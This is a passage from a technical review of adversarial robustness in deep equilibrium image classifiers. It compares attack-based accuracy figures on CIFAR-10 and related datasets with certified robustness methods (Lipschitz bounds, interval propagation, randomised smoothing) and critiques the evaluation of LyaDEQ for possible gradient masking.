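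AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 4 to 5 points more than PGD on both conventional networks, as a stronger attack should, but on both DEQs it lowers accuracy less than ten-step PGD does. Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the better estimate for each network. By this estimate, DEQ-Large trails ResNet-18 by 1.4 points (47.12% against 48.51%), and DEQ-XL trails WRN-34-10 by half a point (51.70% against 52.19%).

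The true gaps are probably wider, because AutoAttack seems to have worked properly only on the conventional networks. When the DEQs classify from their final state and the attacker uses the unrolled gradient from that state, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 5.4 points more than PGD on DEQ-Large and 4.6 points more on DEQ-XL. A drop of that size from the averaged-state figures would leave the DEQs at about 42% and 47%. These two figures are guesses, because nobody has run a well-matched AutoAttack on the averaged output.

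A gap of one or two points also depends on the choice of baseline. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% ± 0.54 accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreactResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. DEQ-Large would narrowly beat that network, which is closely related to ResNet-18, but Yang and colleagues reported no error bars for the DEQs.

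The loss of clean accuracy is easier to measure because it doesn't depend on an attack. Bunzel lists 93.02% for a normally trained ResNet-18, so adversarial training reduced its accuracy by 10.5 points. DEQ-Large lost 12.9 points, from 92.53% to 79.67%. Equal size doesn't mean equal computation either, because the DEQ applies its layer at least eight times to each image.

In their later study, Yang and colleagues wrote that the robustness of general DEQs "still falls behind" that of conventional networks. They had compared the same results using the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack figures for each network, and the DEQs now did worse.

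### Training on random states and adjusting the image

The later study tries to use two features that ordinary networks lack: the classifier can read any solver state, and the image enters at every step. An attacked image can therefore push the state further from the clean image's state at every step, but ordinary adversarial training uses only the prediction at the end of the solve.

For each training batch, Yang and colleagues pick one of the 8 solver states at random and compute the loss there. Over many batches, this trains the network to classify attacked images correctly from every state. The solver can also stop at the chosen state, which raises training speed from 30.2 to 39.9 images per second with PGD and from 24.0 to 30.6 with TRADES. The states for clean and attacked images stay closer together in a network trained this way.

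The second method works at test time and changes the image. It relies on prediction entropy, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. With two classes, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a 50/50 split has 0.69. Yang and colleagues noticed that attacked images tend to leave the network less decided than clean ones. They therefore lower the entropy while the solver runs:

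1. Take two solver steps.
2. Compute the gradient of the entropy with respect to the image, and move the image slightly in the direction that lowers it. Do this ten times, keeping the total change within 8/255.
3. Recompute the current state with the new image, and carry on solving.

For 8 solver steps this adds 40 gradient steps, and the speed falls from 94.9 to 11.7 images per second.

Yang and colleagues justify this with a theorem that links the entropy of a dynamical system to its stability. But that entropy measures how unpredictable the system's path is over time, while prediction entropy measures how undecided the classifier is about a single image. Multiplying all the class scores by ten lowers prediction entropy without changing any decision.

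Attacks usually raise an image's entropy, but not always. Averaged over the 144 attack settings, more than three quarters of clean images had lower entropy than their attacked versions, and in the least favourable setting 69% did. An image that an attack has pushed well inside a wrong class also has low entropy, and lowering that entropy further would reinforce the mistake.

### Results with PGD training and with TRADES

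The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 and for DEQ-Large with each method. The DEQs classify from the second-to-last state. Their PGD figures are the lowest over the 144 settings, and the AutoAttack column uses the resulting gradients.

| Training | Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| PGD | DEQ | 77.89 | 49.45 | 47.58 |
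| PGD | DEQ + image updates | 77.51 | 51.62 | 49.31 |
| PGD | DEQ + random states | 78.93 | 48.18 | 48.09 |
| PGD | DEQ + both | 80.63 | 49.22 | 43.79 |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 81.47 | – | 49.14 |
| TRADES | DEQ | 74.92 | 50.46 | 50.33 |
| TRADES | DEQ + image updates | 73.80 | 51.41 | 50.52 |
| TRADES | DEQ + random states | 77.64 | 51.10 | 49.64 |
| TRADES | DEQ + both | 78.89 | 55.18 | 51.50 |

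The main claim rests on the last row, where the DEQ has 51.50% robust accuracy and ResNet-18 has 49.14%, a lead of 2.4 points. The plain DEQ trained with TRADES, without either method, already has 50.33%, which accounts for about half of that lead. The two methods together add 1.2 points of robust accuracy and 4 points of clean accuracy.

With PGD training, the same combination drops to 43.79%, 3.8 points below the plain DEQ and 4.7 below ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues suggest that the TRADES penalty suits their methods better because it also limits the difference between clean and attacked predictions. That may be right, but differences in attack strength could produce the same pattern.

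AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.09 to 5.43 points more than PGD across the eight DEQs, with the largest gaps on the two networks that used both methods. On the plain DEQ trained with TRADES, the gap was only 0.13 points. If AutoAttack was poorly matched to that network, the plain DEQ's true robust accuracy is below 50.33%, the two methods help more than the table shows, and part of the DEQ's lead over ResNet-18 without them is an artefact. Running an attack that backpropagates through the full solve on all eight networks would test this.

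### Did the attacks reach the image updates?

The updates are a test-time defence, and claims about such defences have often not held up under re-testing. Yang and colleagues therefore followed the guidance of Croce and colleagues and ran transfer and Square attacks. In the transfer test, they used PGD to make adversarial images on one version of the TRADES network and classified them with another.

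| Network under test | Images made on plain DEQ | On DEQ + updates | On DEQ + random states | On DEQ + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ | 50.46 | 50.73 | 56.66 | 57.37 |
| DEQ + updates | 51.58 | 51.41 | 55.60 | 56.09 |
| DEQ + random states | 60.00 | 60.24 | 51.10 | 52.89 |
| DEQ + both | 59.87 | 60.06 | 55.19 | 55.18 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the strongest attack on each network is the one aimed directly at it. But for both networks with image updates, adversarial images made on the same network without the updates came within 0.2 points of the direct attack. The updates' benefit, about 4 points for the network trained on random states, was therefore measured against an attacker who in effect ignores them.

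On 1,000 test images, Square left about 67% accuracy, compared with 53.29% under APGD. A search without gradients should be the weaker attack, but the updates may also be distorting the scores that Square relies on, as happened with the confidence-raising defence that RayS exposed. Square left only 45.34% on the DEQ-Large from the first study, whose clean accuracy was almost the same, and the newer network is unlikely to be 22 points more robust.

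The Square figures have another oddity. Yang and colleagues list one for each of seven unrolled-gradient settings, and the figures range from 66.65% to 67.28%. Square uses no gradient, so the setting shouldn't matter. The differences could be chance, or Square may have been run on scores from the unrolled states instead of the deployed output, which would make it a much weaker test.

Yang and colleagues left out BPDA, which approximates the backward pass, and justify this by citing what Croce and colleagues wrote about a defence that removes noise with a generative model. But Croce and colleagues broke that defence by backpropagating through all of it, so their result supports differentiating through the updates rather than skipping them.

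The published description of the unrolled attack doesn't make clear how the attack treats the updated image. Even if the attack ignores the updates, they may affect its gradient by changing the state at which the unrolling starts.

A simple BPDA attack would run the full defence, take the gradient at the updated image and apply it to the original, treating the updates as an added constant. This approximation is plausible because the updates can move each pixel by at most 8/255. At 11.7 images per second, the forward passes for a ten-step attack on all 10,000 test images would take about two and a half hours. Until someone runs this attack, the 51.50% is best read as a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The better-tested figure is the 49.64% from the same network without the updates, which is half a point above ResNet-18.

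### The best current CIFAR-10 results

The best networks at this bound far outperform any DEQ. MeanSparse WRN-94-16, a very large residual network, has 75.28% robust accuracy on RobustBench, and Bunzel lists its clean accuracy as 93.6%. Even the leaderboard's mean robust accuracy of 53.44% is higher than the DEQ's best figure, and the mean clean accuracy is 87.49%.

Much of the gap comes from data. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They added 50 million images from a diffusion model to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and trained one network, ViT-B/2, both with and without the extra images. The table lists the lowest published robust accuracy for each of their networks and for the DEQs.

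| Network | Extra images | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ-Large, TRADES, both methods | none | 78.89 | 51.50 | AutoAttack |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | none | 81.47 | 49.14 | AutoAttack |
| DEQ-XL | none | 81.17 | 51.70 | PGD, 10 steps |
| WRN-34-10 | none | 86.07 | 52.19 | AutoAttack |
| ViT-B/2 | none | 77.16 | 56.85 | PGD, 40 steps |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.40 | 73.77 | PGD, 40 steps |
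| ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 95.76 | 74.97 | AutoAttack |

Adding the generated images raised ViT-B/2's robust and clean accuracy by about 17 points each, while replacing ResNet-18 with a DEQ added at most 2.4 points. The ViT-B/2 figures come from PGD alone, and AutoAttack would probably lower them by a few points. Without extra data, ViT-B/2 would then be not far ahead of DEQ-XL, and it is a larger network than either DEQ.

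Model size and training time also matter. With the generated images, Wu and colleagues measured 71.31% under AutoAttack for ViT-B/2 after 2,000 epochs, and 74.97% for the larger ViT-L/2 after 10,000 epochs. These gains may have a limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

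Small conventional networks have kept improving too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), an added module raised the combined robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 4.99%. A new DEQ would have to be compared with such networks, not only with the 2021 baselines.

Adversarially trained DEQs have not kept pace. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (February 2026) surveys earlier work and lists no attempt to improve the measured robustness of DEQs after the 2023 study by Yang and colleagues. Its one later entry concerns provable robustness. Training a DEQ on generated data is an obvious next experiment, but the solver makes it slow. At the 30.6 images per second that Yang and colleagues reached with TRADES and random states, one pass through 50 million images would take about 19 days on one card.

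## Proving robustness with certificates

Certificates prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give only an upper bound. The proof does not use an attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds at a stated perturbation size. It is usually well below accuracy under attack, partly because a proof can fail on an image that has no adversarial example nearby.

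### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

Suppose that changing an image by a Euclidean length $r$ can move the list of class scores by a length of at most $Lr$. The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. The gap between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$, because the worst case is that one score falls while the other rises by the same amount. If the right class leads every other class by at least $M$, the prediction stays the same for every change shorter than

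$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a lead of $M = 1.2$ and $L = 2$, the certified radius is 0.424, or about 108/255. Extreme confidence defeats many attacks but doesn't increase this radius, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both $M$ and $L$ by ten.

A general DEQ may have no finite $L$. In the earlier example $f(z, x) = \tanh(2z) + x$, the equilibrium jumps as the input crosses zero. This kind of certificate therefore requires a restricted layer.

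### Monotone DEQs

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, introduced the monotone DEQ, or monDEQ. Its layer is $f(z, x) = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights must satisfy

$$v^{\top}(I - W)\,v \ \ge\ m\,\|v\|^2 \quad \text{for every vector } v,$$

with $m$ a chosen positive number. To keep this true throughout training, they build $W$ from two unrestricted matrices, $W = (1-m)I - A^{\top}A + B - B^{\top}$. The terms in $B$ cancel in the condition, and $A$ can only add to the left-hand side.

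This condition guarantees exactly one fixed point for each input, and it also limits how far that point can move. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, with equilibria that differ by $\Delta z$. The activation never reverses a change or enlarges it, so

$$\Delta z^{\top}(W\Delta z + U\Delta x) \ge \|\Delta z\|^2.$$

Moving the $W$ term to the other side and applying the condition gives $m\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \Delta z^{\top}U\Delta x$, and therefore

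$$\|\Delta z\| \le \frac{\|U\|}{m}\,\|\Delta x\|,$$

where $\|U\|$ is the most that $U$ can lengthen a vector. If the inputs are the same, the bound is zero, so two different equilibria are impossible. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models*, first obtained this bound by another route. They point out that the usual bounds for ordinary networks weaken as the network gets deeper, which would make them useless for a DEQ, whose depth is in effect infinite.

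For a state of one number with $W = -3$, $U = 1$ and $b = 0$, the condition holds with $m = 4$. The equilibrium for a positive input is $x/4$, so the bound of 1/4 is exact. Plain iteration still fails, alternating between 0 and 1 when $x = 1$. A damped step, $\sigma\big((1-\alpha)z + \alpha(Wz + Ux + b)\big)$ with $\alpha = 0.25$, reaches the equilibrium, 0.25, in one step. Winston and Kolter prove that damped iteration converges if $\alpha$ is small enough. Their faster solver, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converges for any positive $\alpha$ but needs a matrix inverse.

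The restriction reduces accuracy to some extent. Their best monDEQ, with about a million parameters, classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and one with 172,000 parameters classified 74.0%. Unrestricted DEQs with the same structure as their small model diverged within a few epochs, even with 300 solver steps.

### Setting the Lipschitz constant in advance

In a monDEQ, training determines $\|U\|/m$. *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) instead lets the designer choose a Lipschitz bound, $\gamma$, before training. Its network, the LBEN, builds $W$ from unrestricted matrices so that the whole map from image to scores always satisfies this bound.

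They also relax Winston and Kolter's condition by allowing a separate positive weight for each hidden unit. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, where the first receives three times the second's value and neither receives anything else from the hidden state. A fixed point exists because the second unit depends only on the input, and the first depends only on the second and the input. This layer fails the original condition for every positive $m$ but satisfies the relaxed one.

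Revay and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and compared the certified constant with the largest sensitivity an adversarial search found. The last two columns give percentage accuracy under a one-step attack with a Euclidean bound.

| Network | Certified constant | Largest sensitivity found | Clean | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted DEQ | – | 239 | 97.92 | 51.25 | 22.1 |
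| monDEQ | – | 7.75 | 97.96 | 44.2 | 11.4 |
| LBEN, $\gamma = 5$ | 5 | 2.91 | 98.19 | 53.6 | 4.6 |
| LBEN, $\gamma = 1$ | 1 | 0.865 | 97.64 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| LBEN, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.2 | 0.184 | 92.59 | 85.6 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary network with a Lipschitz bound | 8.74 | – | 96.45 | – | – |

For $\gamma \le 1$, the search found a sensitivity within about 14% of the certified value, so the bound is fairly tight. The ordinary network, whose figures come from an earlier study, had a looser bound and lower clean accuracy than the LBEN with $\gamma = 1$. Training an LBEN took no longer per epoch than training an unrestricted DEQ.

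The accuracies under attack are less trustworthy than the Lipschitz constants. The unrestricted DEQ looks more robust than the monDEQ under the one-step attack, even though the search found it about thirty times as sensitive. A one-step attack is weak, and Revay and colleagues did not turn their constants into certified accuracies. The bound was also looser on a convolutional network for SVHN, where the certified constant was 2 and the search found 0.8. That network's clean accuracy was 77.25%, compared with 80.5% for a monDEQ.

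### Borrowing designs from ordinary networks

Researchers had meanwhile developed many ordinary layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A stack of such layers also has a constant of at most 1, so the certificate doesn't weaken with depth. One design, the convex potential layer, computes

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W\sigma(W^{\top}x_n + b).$$

Havens, Araujo and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) that this design and several others are special cases of the LBEN. A stack of layers becomes an equilibrium network when the values of all its layers are joined into one long state and each part of that state feeds only the next. Iteration then settles after as many steps as there were layers.

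The conversion must also preserve the certified Lipschitz constant. The known conversion from a monDEQ to an LBEN could make this constant arbitrarily large, which would render the certificate useless. Havens and colleagues replaced the theory's strict inequality with one that allows equality. With that change, a monDEQ with $\|U\| \le m$ becomes an LBEN with a constant of exactly 1. A designer can therefore train an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network, rewrite it as an LBEN and continue training with the extra connections that an equilibrium network allows.

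*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives CIFAR-10 results for these methods, quoted from Havens and colleagues. An LBEN had 45% clean accuracy, with 36% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 4% at 1.0. SLL had 65%, 56% and 11% on the same measures. Gao and colleagues list SLL among the DEQ methods, but it is one of the ordinary layer designs, so its figures may come from an ordinary network. They do not show that an equilibrium network has higher certified accuracy than an ordinary one.

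### Interval bounds on the fixed point

Interval bound propagation checks one image at a time, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to hold for every possible input. It replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, passes these ranges through the network, and checks whether the correct class scores highest for every value in the resulting ranges. In an ordinary network, the method computes the ranges layer by layer. A DEQ has no last layer, so Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, obtain the ranges by solving a second fixed-point equation.

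Take $z = \sigma(-0.5z + x)$ with $\sigma$ the ReLU function, and let the attacker move $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1. Because the weight is negative, the lowest output goes with the highest state and the reverse. The lower and upper bounds therefore satisfy

$$\underline{z} = 0.9 - 0.5\,\overline{z}, \qquad \overline{z} = 1.1 - 0.5\,\underline{z},$$

which gives the range 0.467 to 0.867. The true equilibrium is $x/1.5$, which stays between 0.6 and 0.733. The interval is valid but three times too wide, because it allows the state to be high in one place and low in another at the same moment. If the right class wins whenever $z$ exceeds 0.4, the certificate succeeds. If it wins whenever $z$ exceeds 0.5, the prediction is just as safe but the certificate fails.

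A layer with a unique fixed point can still have several solutions to its interval bound equations. For example, a one-number layer with a weight of $-3$ is monotone, and its true equilibrium lies between 0.225 and 0.275, but its interval equations have three solutions. One is the valid but very loose range from 0 to 1.1, and the other two have a lower bound above the upper one. Wei and Kolter therefore restrict the layer further, so that the interval equations always have exactly one solution. In the one-number case, a weight between $-1$ and 1 is enough.

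In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) trained DEQs to have tight bounds of this kind. The networks' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.28% for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. On the harder Tiny ImageNet it was only 5.55%. Ordinary networks trained with a similar method, CROWN-IBP, reached 33.06% on CIFAR-10 at the same bound, about two points less, according to the abstract reproduced on the website Wizwand. Both CIFAR-10 figures are well below the roughly 50% accuracy that the best adversarially trained DEQs keep under attack, but no future attack can lower the certified figures.

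Other methods reduce the slack in the intervals. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* also computes a box around the network's output by solving an enlarged network, and then bounds the differences between class scores directly. This helps because scores often rise and fall together. If one score is $2z$ and the other is $z + 0.3$, the range for $z$ above puts the first between 0.933 and 1.733 and the second between 0.767 and 1.167. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which class wins. The difference, $z - 0.3$, is at least 0.167, which proves that the first class wins throughout the range for $z$.

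*Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Müller et al., 2021) uses more flexible shapes than boxes, together with an inclusion check. The check starts with a candidate set of states, applies the layer to the whole set, and tests whether the result fits inside the original set. If it does, the set must contain the fixed point for every permitted input. In the example, the range 0.4 to 0.9 maps to 0.45 to 0.9, so it passes. *Semialgebraic representation of monotone deep equilibrium models and applications to certification* (2021) instead writes ReLU as polynomial conditions, which a convex optimiser can bound. That paper's web page now describes a 2023 version of the work by Müller and colleagues as the state of the art.

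### Randomised smoothing

All the methods above need a special layer. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for ordinary classifiers in 2019, works with any network but certifies a different classifier, one that takes a vote:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, many times over, and classify each noisy copy.
2. Take the most common class as the prediction.
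3. From the vote, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the Euclidean radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same class and $\sigma = 0.5$. If we allow a 0.1% chance of error, $p$ is at least about 0.89, which lies 1.23 standard deviations above the mean of the normal curve, so the radius is about 0.61. Because of that chance of error, the guarantee is statistical, unlike those from Lipschitz constants and intervals. It applies only if the deployed system also classifies by voting over noisy copies.

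For a DEQ, voting takes thousands of solves per image. Gao and colleagues needed 12.89 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 88.33 seconds for one ImageNet image. Their serialised version saves time by starting the solver for each batch of noisy copies from the previous batch's final states instead of from zero. The copies differ only in their noise, so their fixed points lie close together and one to three steps are usually enough.

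This shortcut breaks the proof's assumption that votes are independent. If the solver didn't move at all, every vote would repeat the first one, and the classifier would appear unanimous. Gao and colleagues correct for this by rerunning a random subset of the copies with the full solver, starting from zero. They calculate an upper bound on how often the serialised solver votes for the winning class when the full solver does not, and remove that share of the winning votes.

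In the example above, suppose they recheck 1,000 copies, 900 of which voted for the winner, and the full solver disagrees on 5 of those 900. At the required confidence, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 1.9%. They would remove about 170 of the winner's 9,000 votes, and the radius would shrink from 0.61 to about 0.57. They split the permitted error of 0.1% equally between this check and the vote, so the overall guarantee keeps the same confidence.

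The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent at four Euclidean radii, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The first column of figures gives the voting classifier's clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained all the networks on noisy images and certified ResNet-110, an ordinary network, in the same way.

| Network | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 65 | 54 | 41 | 23 | – |
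| DEQ, 30 steps | 67 | 55 | 45 | 23 | 12.89 |
| DEQ, 1 step | 28 | 19 | 13 | 5 | 1.06 |
| Serialised DEQ, 3 steps | 66 | 54 | 45 | 23 | 2.55 |
| Serialised DEQ, 1 step | 63 | 53 | 45 | 22 | 1.79 |

The serialised DEQ with three steps is at most one point less accurate than the full solver and runs five times as fast. The DEQs roughly match ResNet-110 at every radius except 0.5, where they do four points better. On ImageNet, with $\sigma = 1$, a DEQ with 14 solver steps had 45% clean accuracy and 33% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. The serialised version had 44% and 33% in about a third of the time.

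At a radius of 108/255, the serialised DEQ had a certified accuracy of 52%, compared with 36% for SLL and 21% for the LBEN. Gao and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, because their guarantee is only probabilistic. It also requires thousands of solves per image, compared with one for a Lipschitz certificate.

Some of their figures at larger radii do not fit the published settings. With 10,000 copies and a check on 1,000 of them, their formulas limit the serialised method to a radius of about 1.15, even if every vote agrees. Yet they report certified accuracies of 16% at 1.25 and 11% at 1.5, and give the limit as 1.594. The experiments may have used more samples than stated. Until someone confirms this, the figures up to a radius of 1.0 are safer to use.

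Gao and colleagues also attacked the voting classifier with a version of PGD that averages gradients over noisy copies. At a radius of 0.5, accuracy under their strongest attack was 60% and certified accuracy was 45%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. No attack succeeded on a certified image.

Smoothing is much weaker for the usual per-pixel bound of 8/255, which allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Even with more noise ($\sigma = 1$), the 30-step DEQ had a certified accuracy of only 15% at a radius of 1.5, so it would certify at most 15% at 1.74. The interval method certifies 35% at this bound.

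### Exact fixed points and approximate solvers

The Lipschitz proofs concern the exact equilibrium $z^*$, but the deployed network classifies from the solver's approximation $\hat z$. For a monDEQ, the argument that produced the Lipschitz bound also limits this error. If $e$ is the size of $f(\hat z, x) - \hat z$, then

$$\|f(\hat z, x) - z^*\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{m}\,e.$$

Suppose $\|W\| = 2$, $m = 0.5$ and $e = 0.01$. After one last application of the layer, the state lies within 0.04 of the equilibrium. If the final layer doesn't enlarge distances, the gap between two scores can be wrong by up to $\sqrt{2} \cdot 0.04 \approx 0.057$. This error can occur on both the clean image and the attacked one, so the lead of 1.2 in the earlier example shrinks by 0.113 and the certified radius falls from 0.424 to 0.384.

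Solvers usually stop on relative error, so with a tolerance of 0.01 and a state of norm 10, $e$ could be as large as 0.1. The same calculation then leaves a radius of only 0.024. A small $m$ increases this loss of radius and also loosens the Lipschitz bound.

The solver must also meet its tolerance on every input within the radius, including attacked images that the evaluator never sees. A limit on the number of steps or a badly chosen setting can prevent this. On a trained CIFAR-10 monDEQ, Winston and Kolter found that damped iteration failed to converge for any damping parameter $\alpha$ above 0.125, although the fixed point was guaranteed to exist. The convergence theorems for monDEQ solvers let a designer calculate a number of steps that is always enough.

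Interval certificates have the same weakness, because an unfinished solve can produce a false proof. In the example with weight $-0.5$, plain iteration from zero gives the range 0.9 to 1.1 after one step and 0.35 to 0.65 after two. Neither contains all the true equilibria, which run from 0.6 to 0.733. The inclusion check rejects both ranges, because neither maps into itself.

Randomised smoothing does not require the solver to converge, because its proof holds for any function of the noisy image. If the base classifier is a DEQ run for 30 solver steps, the certificate applies to the smoothed version of that 30-step classifier.

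Rounding the weights can also invalidate a proof. If storing $W$ in low precision changes it by a matrix $E$, the margin $m$ can fall by as much as $\|E\|$, so the guarantee of a unique fixed point survives as long as $\|E\| < m$. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) gives a similar condition for the forward and backward solves and bounds how far the equilibrium moves. In its MNIST experiments, monDEQs rounded to three or four bits after training diverged, while those rounded to five or more bits converged. Training with rounding restored provable convergence at four bits.

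### Certificates from 2026

Much of the recent work certifies that the computation is sound, which is necessary but not sufficient for a robustness proof. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* addresses the lack of a guarantee that fixed-point iteration converges, mainly to make DEQs faster. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) proposes a continuation method with a polynomial limit on the amount of computation. Continuation methods generally start with the solution of an easy equation and follow it as the equation gradually changes into the one to be solved.

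*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) studies when a network that controls a physical system is guaranteed to have a solution and to keep that system stable. The result concerns the stability of the controlled system, so it gives no certified radius for an image classifier.

*Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) certifies the direction in which each output moves when an input rises, for a class of layers that model competition for a limited resource. It also finds a sharp boundary beyond which the layer still has a well-defined equilibrium but the direction is no longer certain. The certificate doesn't limit how far an output moves, so an attacker could still push a score across a decision boundary.

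## Applying the tests to two published claims

Two papers claim that settling into an equilibrium makes a network robust without adversarial training. One adds a stability module to a DEQ, and the other trains networks that settle by lowering an energy. Nobody outside the two research groups appears to have published an attack on either, so an evaluator can rely only on the papers' own experiments.

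### LyaDEQ's stability module

In *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023) aimed to give a DEQ the kind of stable equilibria that SODEF seeks in a neural ODE. Their network, LyaDEQ, first uses a feature extractor (a ResNet-20 for colour images, a single layer for MNIST) to reduce each image to 64 numbers, or 128 for CIFAR-100. A DEQ then finds a fixed point $z^*$ with an accelerated form of plain iteration. The stability module transforms $z^*$ and passes the result to a fully connected layer with orthogonal weights.

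The module treats the DEQ as a system that moves over time, $dz/dt = F(z)$ with $F(z) = f(z, x) - z$, which stops at a fixed point. To prove stability, it uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at one point and positive everywhere else. If $V$ falls along every path, every path must end at that point. LyaDEQ learns

$$V(z) = \sigma\big(g(z) - g(0)\big) + \|z\|^2,$$

where $g$ is a small network that is always convex and $\sigma$ is a smoothed ReLU. Wherever $V$ would fall too slowly, the module corrects $F$:

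$$\hat F(z) = F(z) - \nabla V(z)\,\frac{\max(0, \varphi(z))}{\|\nabla V(z)\|^2}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \nabla V(z)^{\top}F(z) + \alpha V(z).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the slowest permitted rate of decay. With the correction, $V$ shrinks exponentially along every path.

The proof doesn't cover the DEQ's fixed points, however. $V$ is zero only at $z = 0$, so the corrected system carries every state to zero, whatever the image. At the DEQ's own fixed point, $F(z^*) = 0$ and $\varphi = \alpha V(z^*)$, so the correction applies unless $z^*$ is itself zero. Leaving out $g$ for simplicity gives $V = \|z\|^2$ and $\nabla V = 2z$, and the module returns

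$$\hat F(z^*) = -2z^*\,\frac{\alpha\|z^*\|^2}{4\|z^*\|^2} = -\frac{\alpha}{2}\,z^*.$$

This isn't zero, so $z^*$ is no longer an equilibrium of the corrected system. The paper also describes no integration of that system over time; the network evaluates $\hat F$ once, at $z^*$, and passes the result on. In the simple case the module therefore only multiplies the state by a constant, which can't protect any image. (The same is true if the code uses $z^*$ in place of $F$.) With $g$ included, the module computes a more complicated function of $z^*$. But the attacker's change to $x$ has already moved $z^*$, as in any DEQ, and the module still has no way to pull the state back to the clean image's state.

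The orthogonal layer is meant to keep the fixed points of different classes apart, as the fixed reference vectors in SODEF are. But multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves distances, so the layer can't itself move two points farther apart. It can help only by changing what the rest of the network learns.

### LyaDEQ's results

Chu and colleagues ran two attacks, PGD and I-FGSM, which is PGD started from the clean image instead of a random point nearby. Both used steps of 1/255, with 2 steps at a bound of 2/255 and 10 steps at 8/255. At the larger bound, the edges of a pixel's allowed range are 16 steps apart, so 10 steps can't move a pixel from one edge to the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD, after ordinary training.

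| Dataset | DEQ, clean | DEQ, 2/255 | DEQ, 8/255 | LyaDEQ, clean | LyaDEQ, 2/255 | LyaDEQ, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.99 | 45.98 | 45.23 | 96.59 | 50.72 | 50.35 |
| SVHN | 95.37 | 67.06 | 51.22 | 95.21 | 71.35 | 70.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.71 | 33.37 | 11.12 | 87.87 | 45.04 | 43.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.23 | 11.85 | 3.10 | 61.30 | 21.86 | 19.55 |

On CIFAR-10, LyaDEQ's accuracy falls 43 points under an attack of two tiny steps, then only one more point when the perturbation bound quadruples. Chu and colleagues present this insensitivity to attack size as a strength, but it is also a standard symptom of gradient masking. One possible cause is that the gradient is useful on about half of the images and zero or wrong on the rest.

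There may be another fault in the MNIST results. Researchers usually test MNIST at bounds of 0.2 or 0.3, at least 25 times as large as 2/255, yet here two steps of 1/255 fooled both networks on about half of the digits. A difference in how the clean and attacked images were prepared, such as their scaling, could make accuracy drop suddenly and then stay flat. Running the attack with a bound of zero would test for this in minutes, since it should reproduce the clean accuracy exactly.

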